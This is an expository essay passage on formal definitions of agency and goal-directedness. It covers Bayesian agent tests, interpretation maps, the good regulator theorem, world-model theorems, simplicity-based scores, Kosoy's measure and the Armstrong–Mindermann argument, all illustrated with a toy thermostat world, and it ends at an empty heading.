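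*Agents and Devices* proposes penalizing devices for computation time as well, since planning is slow. If agents aren't penalized for planning, however, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests doubling the penalty for each bit of a goal. The no-go theorem therefore means that the Bayesian test's result depends mostly on the weights, but it doesn't refute the test.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead restricts what a goal may be about. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some function of its own actions, so a goal should be about the effects of actions, not the actions themselves. This excludes the crudest invented goals, but we can often tell from an effect which action caused it. If we reverse the heater's effect again and keep its rule, it scores 1.18 bits out of 1.58 for a utility function that ranks the extreme temperatures 0 and 4 highest,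 2 next, and 1 and 3 lowest. Nobody gave the heater this goal, and a test for adaptation would find no goal.

The paper also acknowledges that the score covers only the situations the part encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different places. It suggests that testing behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

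### Whose predictions?

If prediction is the criterion, agency seems to depend on who is predicting. *Agents and Devices* accepts this and calls its result a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer knows and how efficiently they can apply each explanation. McGregor and colleagues likewise treat the intentional stance as optional, and as something we can often apply to the same system in several ways.

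Filan, who proposed the bottle cap and the liver as counterexamples to other definitions, disagrees. If an optimiser is a system that we can predict only by assuming a goal, it stops being one once someone has its source code and can compute what it will do. He regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. He wants a definition that lets us tell whether a program optimises by inspecting it, without running it. This is partly because someone who trains a program for high reward might unknowingly select one that optimises for something else. In a later review of his post, he writes that he knows of no such definition.

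A commenter takes the opposite view, that optimisers exist only in the minds of observers. The commenter says bubbles in boiling water appear, travel, grow, split and vanish much as bacteria do, but don't seem like agents because we understand them. Filan replies that UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, still seems to him to be optimising even though he can understand every detail of it. This is only an intuition, but it counts against the idea that things seem like agents only because we don't understand them.

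Filan's argument about source code applies to the Bayesian test. An observer who knows a deterministic program puts nearly all the weight on that one device, so the probability of an agent can hardly rise above 1/2, whatever the program does. One reply is to fix the observer by stating the devices, the goals and their weights, so that everyone who does the calculation gets the same answer. The answer is then not a matter of opinion, but it still depends on the chosen observer, and someone has to justify that choice.

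Rajcic and Søgaard think no such choice would make the measurement objective. Wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger would all predict the same path through a maze. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a model, not a property of the system itself.

They also doubt that looking inside the system would help. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of the goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Filan, because the weights determine everything a network does. We could identify a network's task by running it on a few examples, so its weights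 contain the information even though these classifiers couldn't extract it.

Two heaters illustrate the disagreement. One looks up its setting in a table with a row for each temperature. The other calculates the next temperature for each of its three settings and picks the one that brings the room closest to 2. They always behave identically, so all three tests give the same results for both. Filan should consider the second a better candidate for an optimiser because it compares possible outcomes. We would have to examine what their internal states do to tell them apart.

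## Testing whether internal states work as beliefs

The tests that compare goals with behaviour use only a part's inputs and outputs. A stricter test also examines the part's internal states. We try to assign each state a belief about the outside world. When an input moves the part from one state to another, the new state's belief must follow from the old belief and that input by Bayes' rule.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) develop this test for systems that only receive inputs in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. Biehl and Virgo (2022) add actions and goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. They assume complete knowledge of the system's dynamics and ask whether a description in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with those dynamics. *Agents and Devices* instead compares how well rival explanations predict behaviour.

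### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Biehl and Virgo describe the part under test as a Moore machine, which has

- internal states m
- inputs s
- an update rule, possibly random, that gives the next state m′ from m and s
- an output ω(m) that depends only on the internal state.

The heater in the thermostat world is a Moore machine. Its setting is both its state and its output, and its input is the new temperature.

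The beliefs and goals concern an imagined world, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a hidden state h. When the decision-maker takes action a, it earns a reward r(h, a), and the world produces a new hidden state h′ and a sensor value s with probability k(h′, s | h, a). The decision-maker sees s but not h, and tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its best action depends on the past only through its current belief about h.

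An interpretation combines a POMDP with a map that gives each machine state m a probability distribution b(h | m). Biehl and Virgo call on two conditions. The first is that whenever input s can take the machine from m to m′,

b(h′ | m′) = Σ_h k(h′, s | h, ω(m)) b(h | m) / Σ_g Σ_h k(g, s | h, ω(m)) b(h | m),

where g runs over all possible next hidden states. The right-hand side is Bayes' rule. If the belief at m gives the input s a probability of zero, the denominator is zero and the condition allows any next state. The second condition is that ω(m) is the best action for the belief b(h | m).

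Suppose that before every step, someone puts cheese to a mouse's left or right with equal probability. The mouse then smells cheese from one side, which is the correct side with probability 0.8. It remembers only the latest smell, so it has two internal states, L and R, and it goes to the side it remembers. In the POMDP, it earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese.

Let L stand for a probability of 0.8 that the cheese is on the left, and R for a probability of 0.2. The probability that the cheese is on the left and the smell comes from the left is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability that the cheese is on the right and the smell comes from the left is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After a smell from the left, Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 that the cheese is on the left, which is the belief we assigned to L. The same calculation for a smell from the right gives 0.2,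 the belief we assigned to R. Going left from L succeeds with probability 0.8, and the mouse's moves don't affect where the cheese will be next, so its action is optimal and both conditions hold.

The interpretation fails if we assume instead that the cheese never moves. A second smell in a row from the left should then raise the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.8 to 0.94, but the mouse stays in state L. L could therefore only stand for complete certainty about which side the cheese is on. A smell from the other side wouldn't change that certainty, so R would have to stand for the same belief as L.

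Biehl and Virgo's example uses a POMDP with two hidden states that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of the first hidden state. Its output is 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. From m = 1, the input 1 takes the machine to m = 9/13. In the POMDP, the first hidden state persists with probability 1/2 and then produces this input with probability 9/10. Otherwise, the process moves to the second hidden state, which produces the input with probability 2/5. Bayes' rule then gives the first hidden state a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20) = 9/13, which matches the machine's new state.

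### Trivial and rival interpretations

Neither condition depends on the mouse's real surroundings. If the smell comes from the mouse's own fur, the mouse's beliefs are wrong but still consistent. Virgo and colleagues want to allow for this, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another.

One machine can also have several interpretations. For the mouse, we could assume that the smell is 90% reliable and adjust the beliefs to match. We could also reverse both the belief and the goal. If the mouse believed that the smell usually came from the side without the cheese, and wanted to avoid the cheese, it should still go towards the smell. Biehl and Virgo point out that a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden state, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

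Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states stand for the same belief. We can exclude such interpretations by requiring at least two states to stand for different beliefs, but this requirement is very strict. Virgo and colleagues show that a finite machine has only trivial interpretations if every input can take it from any state to any other. Suppose the mouse stores the wrong side once in a hundred steps. A smell from the left can then lead to L or R, so both must stand for the same belief. An error rate of one in a billion has the same effect, because the condition depends only on which transitions are possible. Since most physical memories can fail, a usable test would have to tolerate approximate updating, which Virgo and colleagues leave for future work.

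At the same time, the requirement is too weak to exclude the bystander bit. C alternates between 0 and 1 without any input, so we can interpret 0 as certainty that the current step is even and 1 as certainty that it is odd. If the goal is to output 0 on even steps and 1 on odd ones, C also acts optimally.

The test also does not distinguish the heater that looks up its setting from the one that calculates it. An interpretation may assign the same belief to many internal states, so it can leave out the variables that the second heater uses for its calculations. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation, this test does not depend on how the machine came to exist.

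### A good regulator theorem for embodied agents

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the 1970 theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. It also has apparent counterexamples, such as Braitenberg vehicles, which are simple machines whose sensors drive their motors directly. These vehicles seem to pursue goals without a model.

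For Conant and Ashby, a model behaves like a simplified copy of what it models. Virgo and colleagues require only that an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to the regulator. Each belief is a set of environment states that the regulator considers possible, without probabilities. After the regulator acts and receives a sensor value, the observer works out which states could have followed from the old set and removes those that conflict with the sensor value. The new belief must contain all the remaining states, but it may also contain others, as if the regulator had forgotten something.

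To define regulation, the observer chooses a good set, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset R that the coupled system never leaves once it is there. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently with its environment's dynamics, and as believing, in every state, that its goal is met.

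The proof mostly consists of rewriting R as a belief for each agent state. When the agent is in state x, its belief is the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in R. The beliefs update correctly if and only if the system never leaves R.

We can apply this directly to the thermostat world. Let the heater be the agent, and let the good set contain every combination in which the temperature is between 1 and 3. The largest possible R has seven combinations of temperature and heater setting, but we can also use a smaller one with only three. They give the heater different beliefs about the temperature:

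| Heater setting | Belief with the smaller R | Belief with the largest R |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

Both columns are consistent. In the second, for example, the belief for heating is that the temperature could be 1 or 2, so the next reading should be 2 or 3. If the reading is 3, the heater switches to cooling, and the belief for cooling includes 3.

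The theorem has no exceptions because it allows trivial models. A doorstop, for example, has only one state and therefore only one belief. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the detective's beliefs depend on the clues. Virgo and colleagues, who give both examples, suggest that the difference lies in how far the agent and its environment are intertwined, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

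By this definition, the bystander bit is also a good regulator of the room's temperature. Once the room is at 2 with the heater off, it stays that way, and both values of C can stand for the correct belief that the room is in this state. The model is trivial because the belief doesn't depend on C, but the bit still qualifies because the definition of regulation doesn't require the agent to influence the outcome.

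The room is also a good regulator of the heater's setting if we begin each time step with the heater's update instead of the room's. We can then interpret a room at 2 as believing that the heater is off. Virgo and colleagues note that their definition is almost symmetrical between agent and environment, and that calling one side the agent is a stance the observer takes.

### An observer's description or the system's own model

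The observer has to choose the system's boundary, its goal and how it is supposed to achieve that goal. Virgo and colleagues therefore treat the model as something the observer attributes to the system. They don't think this makes the attribution arbitrary, because the system's dynamics determine which interpretations are possible.

They mention several ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every division, goal and set R together, or score them and keep the best. One could also use biological arguments to fix the good set, for instance by including only states in which the system still exists. That last option resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's use of viability and would have the same difficulty with a missile or a chess program.

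Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, argue that these theories leave an important ambiguity unresolved, because an observer can describe even a simple feedback system as if it were performing Bayesian inference, even if nothing in the system implements the observer's model. They credit work on interpretation maps with clarifying how the observer's description relates to the system itself, but object that this work starts with a successful regulator and doesn't explain how such a system arises.

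One proposal is to look for variables that the system generates for itself. In this account, an agent compresses the state of its microscopic parts into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain what those parts do. Such a system can also anticipate its own future state, and a difference between the anticipated and actual states can trigger a correction. One example is *E. coli*, which suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of running out of oxygen. The bacteria can evolve a weaker response if the relationship between temperature and oxygen is reversed.

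This identifies what a purely interpretive account leaves out, but it isn't yet a test we could run on an unlabelled world. Horibe and Suzuki list several information measures that might reveal such variables, but concede that these measures are also an observer's probabilistic descriptions. The bacterial example also depends on evolution, just as the thermostat depends on a designer to adapt its rule.

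### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

If interpretations are so easy to find, we might look for behaviour that only a particular internal structure could produce. Scott Garrabrant has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth has called for selection theorems, results about the structure that systems must have if they perform well across many environments. Altair and colleagues (2024) try to state Garrabrant's question as a precise conjecture in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*.

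A look-up table that lists the right action for every possible history behaves exactly like an agent that plans, but contains no beliefs, goals or planning. Any theorem that infers agent structure from behaviour therefore has to exclude huge tables, for instance by limiting the length of the system's description. It also has to define agent structure so that a planner qualifies however its parts are arranged. A general theorem of this kind would be much stronger than the good regulator theorem, which applies even to objects as simple as a doorstop.

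Some theorems concern one component of that structure, a model of the world. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that we can recover an environment's transition probabilities from the choices of any sufficiently general agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends their result.

The original theorem assumes that

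- the environment has finitely many states and actions, its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other
- the agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions deterministically
- we can give the agent any goal made of up to n successive subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences
- for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

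The number n is the depth of the goals. For a transition with true probability p, we can then find an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent, p = 1/2 and n = 101, this is about 0.07.

### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

To estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, we offer the agent a bet on how often it will land in s′ when it takes action a in state s a fixed number of times, such as twenty. It can bet on at most k times or on more than k times, and its first action indicates which bet it has chosen. We repeat this with different values of k and note where the agent changes its bet.

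Suppose p = 0.35. The probability of landing in s′ at most 6 times out of 20 is 0.42, and the probability of at most 7 times is 0.60. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more" for k = 6 and on "at most" for k = 7, so we can infer that p is roughly 0.3 to 0.35. More repetitions make this estimate more accurate. A nearly optimal agent might change its bet at a slightly lower or higher k, which adds to the error.

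Cifuentes extends this to agents that act at random, provided δ is less than 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could meet the requirement by tossing a coin for every bet, so we could learn nothing from its choices. For smaller δ, we look for the value of k at which the agent's preferred bet changes, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Cifuentes also shows that goals offering only two alternative sequences are enough, at least for deterministic agents. We can ask the agent to choose between landing in s′ a certain number of times in a row and missing it a certain number of times in a row. This greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must master, and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

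The result for partial observability is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent can achieve these goals by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. With no time limit, it will eventually visit the required state as often as necessary. The agent needs to know p only to choose the right bet, and it may not notice when it has won.

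This works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment. If we stated them in terms of observations, an agent that couldn't distinguish any states could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. So the extension shows that an agent needs a world model to win bets about hidden states, which is a less natural demand than achieving goals it can observe. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to balance success against speed.

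Under an interpretation map, the mouse's beliefs can be consistent and entirely wrong. These theorems also rule that out for an agent that succeeds at all these goals, because its choices must reflect the true probabilities. They don't cover the thermostat's heater, since it pursues one goal and we can't ask it to bet on anything.

But the theorems don't solve the agent structure problem. The procedure treats the agent as a black box, so it would recover the same probabilities from a sufficiently large look-up table that maps goals and histories to actions. In this sense, an agent "contains" a world model if its choices carry enough information to reconstruct one, whether or not it uses anything like a model to make those choices.

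### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

Everyone in this debate takes the interface as given, meaning the variables that count as actions and observations. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, keep that assumption but describe the same interface in three ways:

- an environment model predicts future observations for any sequence of actions
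- an agent model predicts future actions for any sequence of observations
- a joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when the agent and environment are coupled.

Each model groups histories that lead to the same predictions. These groups are the states of the smallest model that predicts as well as one using the full history. The three models predict different things, so they can have very different numbers of states.

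In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment contains a hidden bit. Action 0 replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After every action, the agent receives a noisy observation of the bit. Suppose 20% of observations are wrong. While the agent keeps choosing action 1, each observation of a 1 quadruples the odds that the bit is 1, and each observation of a 0 divides them by four. The odds can grow or shrink without limit, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

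The agent in the example is a controller with three memory states, so the agent model is finite. It resets the bit, leaves it unchanged for one or two steps, and then resets it again. The joint model has only five states, because long runs of action 1 never happen.

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the coupled agent might take. Any other action leads to a permanent failure state. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the restricted model has six states. In general, the joint model doesn't determine the unrestricted environment model, which includes what would happen if the agent acted differently.

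A compact model learned from an agent's normal behaviour may therefore be little help in predicting the effects of new behaviour. This also helps explain why the world-model theorems require agents that can pursue many goals. An agent with one fixed routine needs to distinguish only the situations that arise in that routine.

In the thermostat world, let the heater's setting be the action and the new temperature the observation. The environment model has five states, one for each temperature. The agent model has one state, because the next setting depends only on the new temperature. Once the room has settled, the joint model also has one state.

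If we swap the labels, the room becomes an agent with five states, and the heater becomes an environment with one. We can't tell from these models which labeling is correct, but the models do depend on where we draw the boundary. If we group the bystander bit with the heater and count its value as part of the action, the agent model has two states instead of one, while the environment model still has five.

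## Choosing among rival divisions by simplicity

Several candidates usually pass the same test for goals. In the thermostat world, freezing the heater H has the same effect on the room as freezing H together with the bystander bit C. The heater, the room and the bystander bit all count as good regulators of something, and the heater's behaviour fits many goals besides keeping the temperature at 2. The usual way to choose among the candidates that pass is to take the simplest, following Occam's razor.

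Three different things can be simple or complicated here:

- the division, which says which factors belong to the part
- the goal we attribute to the part
- the dynamics, meaning the rules that the part and its environment follow once we have separated them.

We can measure each by its description length L in bits and subtract the total from the candidate's fit:

score = fit − L(division) − L(goal) − L(dynamics)

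Subtracting description length from fit makes sense if fit is the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. With this measure of fit, the hypothesis with the highest score is the most probable one, provided that a hypothesis of L bits has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ. But many tests measure something else. The freezing test uses bits to measure how improbable the normal outcome is when we freeze a part, and treating one of those bits as equal to one bit of description is a further choice.

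### The bystander bit under three codes

The freezing test gives 3.9 bits for both {H} and {H, C}, and we can attribute the same goal, T = 2, to both. If we leave the dynamics aside for now, the choice between them depends on how we encode the division.

One code lists the factors in the part, followed by a stop symbol. There are four symbols (T, H, C and stop), so each takes 2 bits. Another code uses one bit for each of the three factors to record whether it is in the part, so every division takes 3 bits. We could also list the factors in the environment, since either list determines the division.

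| Code | Length of {H} | Length of {H, C} | Fit minus length, {H} | Fit minus length, {H, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list the part | 4 | 6 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| yes or no for each factor | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| list the environment | 6 | 4 | −2.1 | −0.1 |

So we get the heater alone only if we penalize each factor in the part. This convention is sensible because we don't want agents to include idle variables, but it excludes the bystander bit by itself, so simplicity adds nothing. In using this code, we also assume that T, H and C are the right units to count.

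Including the dynamics doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose we write each part's rule as a table with a row for every combination of its own state and its input. If C belongs to the environment, the two tables take 123 bits, and if C belongs to the heater, they take 112. The totals differ because C doubles the number of rows in whichever table it joins and the room's table is already longer than the heater's, which has nothing to do with agency. If we allow three parts, C gets its own table and the total falls to 61 bits, which is a better reason to leave C out of the heater. But the total is also 61 bits if we merge T and H into one part, so we can't use this code to decide whether the heater and the room are separate.

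### A constant that more data can't remove

The algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity K of a description is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, so we don't have to choose a particular code for tables or lists. But K has two drawbacks.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with K above a million bits and print it. That program would be a description of the string shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice we can only use the shortest description found so far, and someone may later find a shorter one.

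K can also shift by a constant when we change the programming language. If a translator between two languages takes 200 bits, the shift can be larger than the number of bits needed to describe the whole thermostat world. Listing the successor of each of its 30 states takes only 30 × log₂ 30, or about 147 bits.

More data can help if the candidates differ in fit. Suppose someone repeatedly resets T and H at random, and we credit the heater with 3.9 bits each time the room recovers. The bystander bit gets no credit. After 52 resets the heater leads by more than 200 bits, and changing the language can no longer reverse the order. The same credit also offsets the bits needed to specify the goal. Naming one of three variables and one of five temperatures takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 5 bits, which is exactly the 3.9-bit credit for one recovery, so the goal gives no net gain until the second recovery.

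{H} and {H, C} don't differ in fit. After a million resets they are still tied, so the language decides between them forever.

### Preferences of patterns on a grid

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses a preference for simple goals without choosing a division at all. Preference utilitarianism is the moral view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. To apply it to a world in which nobody has marked the agents, Oesterheld has to extract preferences from physical objects. His world is a cellular automaton, and his objects are structures, where a structure gives particular values to a finite set of cells at some time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a structure has the utility function u:

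P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

The prior P(u) is higher for functions with shorter descriptions. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "someone who wanted u chose this structure", although he knows there was no such chooser. He compares the procedure to putting an odd organism into different situations and seeing what it promotes. Entropy rises in almost any situation, so its rise around an organism is not evidence that the organism wants it to rise.

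In the thermostat world, suppose the room is at 2 and the heater is off (H = 0). We consider six utility functions with equal prior weight. Five favour a next temperature as close as possible to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 respectively, and the sixth is constant, so it favours no outcome. An agent with a target of 2 would certainly choose H = 0, an indifferent agent would choose it with probability 1/3, and an agent with any other target would never choose it. The heater's utility function therefore has a target of 2 with probability 3/4 and is constant with probability 1/4. The result for {H, C} is the same, because C halves both likelihoods.

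Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every possible structure and relies on meaningless structures having high probabilities only for constant utility functions. That doesn't happen in this example. C doesn't affect the temperature, so every chooser would pick C = 0 with probability 1/2, and all six probabilities stay at 1/6. Observing the bystander bit therefore doesn't make a constant utility function more likely. Oesterheld's approach would work here only if the prior gave most of its weight to constant functions.

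Summing over all structures also counts the same preference many times. In a world with 20 factors, 18 of them as idle as C, over 260,000 parts contain the heater and leave out the room, and each gets the same probabilities as {H}. Each factor added to an agent halves the number of parts that contain it, so small agents count for more. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and this is one way that could happen. He also notes that his formula is incomputable, that its sum may diverge, and that specifying P(structure | u) seems to require a solved theory of rational choice.

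### How rarely a random policy does as well

Every policy has some reward function that fits it, as *Goals and short descriptions* also notes. The fit is more informative if the reward function is much simpler than the policy, or if few other policies would earn as much reward.

Vanessa Kosoy's measure combines these two considerations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the intelligence of a program G as

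g = −log₂ Pr[ loss of π ≤ loss of G* ],

where

- G* is the policy that G actually carries out
- π is a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ
- the loss is the expected loss under a prior ζ over hypotheses about the world, for a given loss function.

To infer a program's goal, Kosoy gives each utility function U a weight proportional to 2^(g − K(U)), where K(U) is the complexity of U and g measures how well the program does by U compared with baseline policies. A program that does better than all but one in a thousand baseline policies has a g of about 10 bits. This is like Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, except that it compares policies instead of outcomes. A more complex goal gets the same weight as a simpler one only if the program's success at it is correspondingly rarer among baseline policies.

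In the thermostat world, let the loss be the share of the 15 starts that fail to settle at the goal. The heater's policies are the 3⁵ = 243 rules that choose a setting for each new temperature. Only sign(2 − T) makes the room settle at 2 from every start. If C is part of the agent, 32 of the 7,776 rules work, which is again one in 243. The room's policies are all the tables that give the next temperature for each combination of T and H, and one in 25 brings the heater to 0 from every start. All policies are equally likely in the baseline, and a goal's complexity is the length of the description needed to name a variable and then a value.

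| Part and goal | Policies that do as well | g (bits) | Length of goal (bits) | g minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {H}, T = 2 | 1 in 243 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| {H, C}, T = 2 | 1 in 243 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| {T}, H = 0 | 1 in 25 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| {C}, T = 2 | all | 0 | 3.9 | −3.9 |

The measure correctly implies that the bystander bit doesn't pursue a temperature, but it leaves {H} and {H, C} tied. The heater scores higher than the room, though how much higher depends on the baseline. If we count only rooms whose temperature changes by at most one unit per step, one in 108 works and the room's g rises to 6.8 bits.

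Invented goals score low, as they should. Suppose we say the heater's goal is for its setting to equal sign(2 − T). Only one of the 243 rules achieves this, so g is 7.9 bits, but specifying one of 243 rules also takes 7.9 bits, so the difference is zero. The invented goal takes fewer bits to describe in a language that has a short expression for sign(2 − T). We can correct for this by drawing the baseline policies from a simplicity prior in the same language, because short policies are then drawn more often and g falls too. Kosoy and Appel suggest using simplicity priors for both ξ and ζ.

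That choice puts a ceiling on g − K(U), like the one on the probability of an agent in *Agents and Devices*. Suppose a planner of c bits, including a description of the world, can find the best policy for any goal. The baseline then gives a best policy for U a probability of at least about 2^−(K(U) + c), so g − K(U) is at most about c, however capable the part is. We can raise the ceiling by making baseline policies less likely the more computing time they need, so that good policies become rare when planning is hard. This doesn't raise the ceiling for the heater, because finding its best rule takes almost no computation.

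### Which programs does a world run?

The measure g applies to a program, so in an unlabelled world we first have to find out which programs are running. One could write a bridge rule, which specifies where in the physical state the program's inputs and outputs are. But Kosoy and Appel remark that a rule connecting a computer to its observations takes about as long to describe as one connecting a random clump of dust in outer space to the same observations, so simplicity gives us little reason to choose the computer.

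Kosoy and Appel replace bridge rules with a joint hypothesis about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. Roughly, a program runs if the physical state carries information about its output. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. In either case, the lamp is lit with probability at least 0.2 and dark with probability at least 0.1, so the two distributions overlap by 0.3. At most that share of the lamp's behaviour can be treated as independent of the program, so the program runs with probability at least 0.7. They call the general procedure the bridge transform, and it extends this calculation to many programs and to uncertainty without definite probabilities.

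Such uncertainty is essential because if we already know that 2 + 2 is 4, we can't meaningfully ask whether the world would be different if the answer were 5. Kosoy says in the comments that with ordinary probabilistic hypotheses, more or less every program counts as always running.

To apply this to the thermostat, we replace the heater's known rule with the unknown output of a program that receives the new temperature. While the room warms from 0 to 2, we can infer from the heater's settings what the program returns for 1 and 2. Once the room has settled, we can infer only what it returns for 2. The program therefore runs only on the inputs that actually occur, wherever the variables that carry it out are. But we chose to write the physics as depending on this program. We could equally write the room's next temperature, or the marble's velocity, as the output of a program, and those programs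 would run too. The framework therefore requires a hypothesis about how physics depends on computation instead of a boundary in space.

That dependence can also disappear when we mix hypotheses. Suppose a physical bit either copies a program's output or reverses it, and the program runs in both cases. If each case has probability 1/2 and nothing records which one is true, we can no longer infer the output from the bit, and we can't conclude that the program runs.

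The bridge transform can show that a program runs but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal further computations. The loss therefore must never rise when the world runs more programs, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. This means the framework currently can't describe an agent that would prefer some worlds not to exist. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people seem to have such preferences, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They list several possible responses, including that something is wrong with the formalism.

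### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the main argument against choosing goals by simplicity. They consider a person whose complete policy π we know, and try to explain it with a reward function R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

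Without further assumptions, every reward fits, because there is always a planner that outputs the policy π whatever the reward. Longer observation wouldn't help, since we already know the whole policy. Acting on the wrong reward can also serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever an assistant then does for the person, its regret under some reward is at least half the maximum possible.

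Occam's razor might be expected to help, but three degenerate pairs are very short. For the heater, they are:

- a planner that always outputs sign(2 − T), with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the setting sign(2 − T) and 0 for any other
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the setting sign(2 − T) and 0 for any other.

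Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these pairs are among the shortest that fit. We can get π from any pair that fits by applying its planner to its reward, so π is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. We can then build each degenerate pair from π with a few more instructions, so each is at most a constant c longer than the simplest pair, where c depends on how easily the language expresses these operations. They call a language reasonable if c is small. They concede that one can invent a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0, and that deciding which languages are reasonable is an open problem.

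A similar argument shows that we can't use simplicity to tell whether an agent wants a thing or its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward R as if it were −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and reversing both signs adds only a few bits to the description. The heater could be described as a competent device with the goal of keeping the room near 2, or as a completely incompetent one with the goal of keeping it as far from 2 as possible.

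Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended explanation of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even for the same person when the questions come in a different order. An explanation that fits our judgements must therefore contain information that isn't in the behaviour. This argument is a conjecture, but if it is right, simplicity may favour a wrong explanation of a human. It doesn't apply to the heater, whose intended explanation is about as short as its rivals, so simplicity can't decide between them.

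### From policies to divisions

The argument about short pairs also applies to divisions of a physical system. Let D be the complete dynamics of a world with n factors. A decomposition now consists of a division into a part and its environment, a planner and a goal for the part, and a rule for the environment. Coupling the part to its environment gives back D, so D is at most slightly more complex than the simplest decomposition.

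Conversely, we can specify any subset of the n factors (three in the thermostat world) with n yes-or-no answers, copy their rule out of D, call it a planner that ignores its goal, and set the goal to zero. Each of the 2ⁿ − 2 possible parts therefore has a decomposition that is at most n bits plus a constant longer than the simplest one. Swapping the labels "agent" and "environment" also adds only a constant, as reversing the signs of the planner and the reward did. We therefore can't determine from description length alone where the agent is or which side of the boundary it is on.

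All these decompositions reproduce the dynamics perfectly, so the argument doesn't apply to scores that require more than that. Kosoy's measure, g, requires a part to achieve its goal better than most policies would. If the goal is constant, every policy does equally well and g is 0. If the heater's goal is to be as far from 2 as possible, every policy does at least as well as the heater's, and g is again 0. A reward for copying the heater's own rule gives no net gain either, once we subtract the reward's length.

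This works because the measure assumes that an agent is good at getting what it wants, which we can't observe. Suppose the owner of a thermostat sets it to 3, but its sensor reads one unit too high. The heater computes sign(3 − (T + 1)), which is sign(2 − T), so it behaves exactly like an accurate thermostat set to 2. Kosoy's measure attributes the goal T = 2 to both, and nothing in the behaviour shows that the owner wanted 3.

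### What could exclude the degenerate pairs

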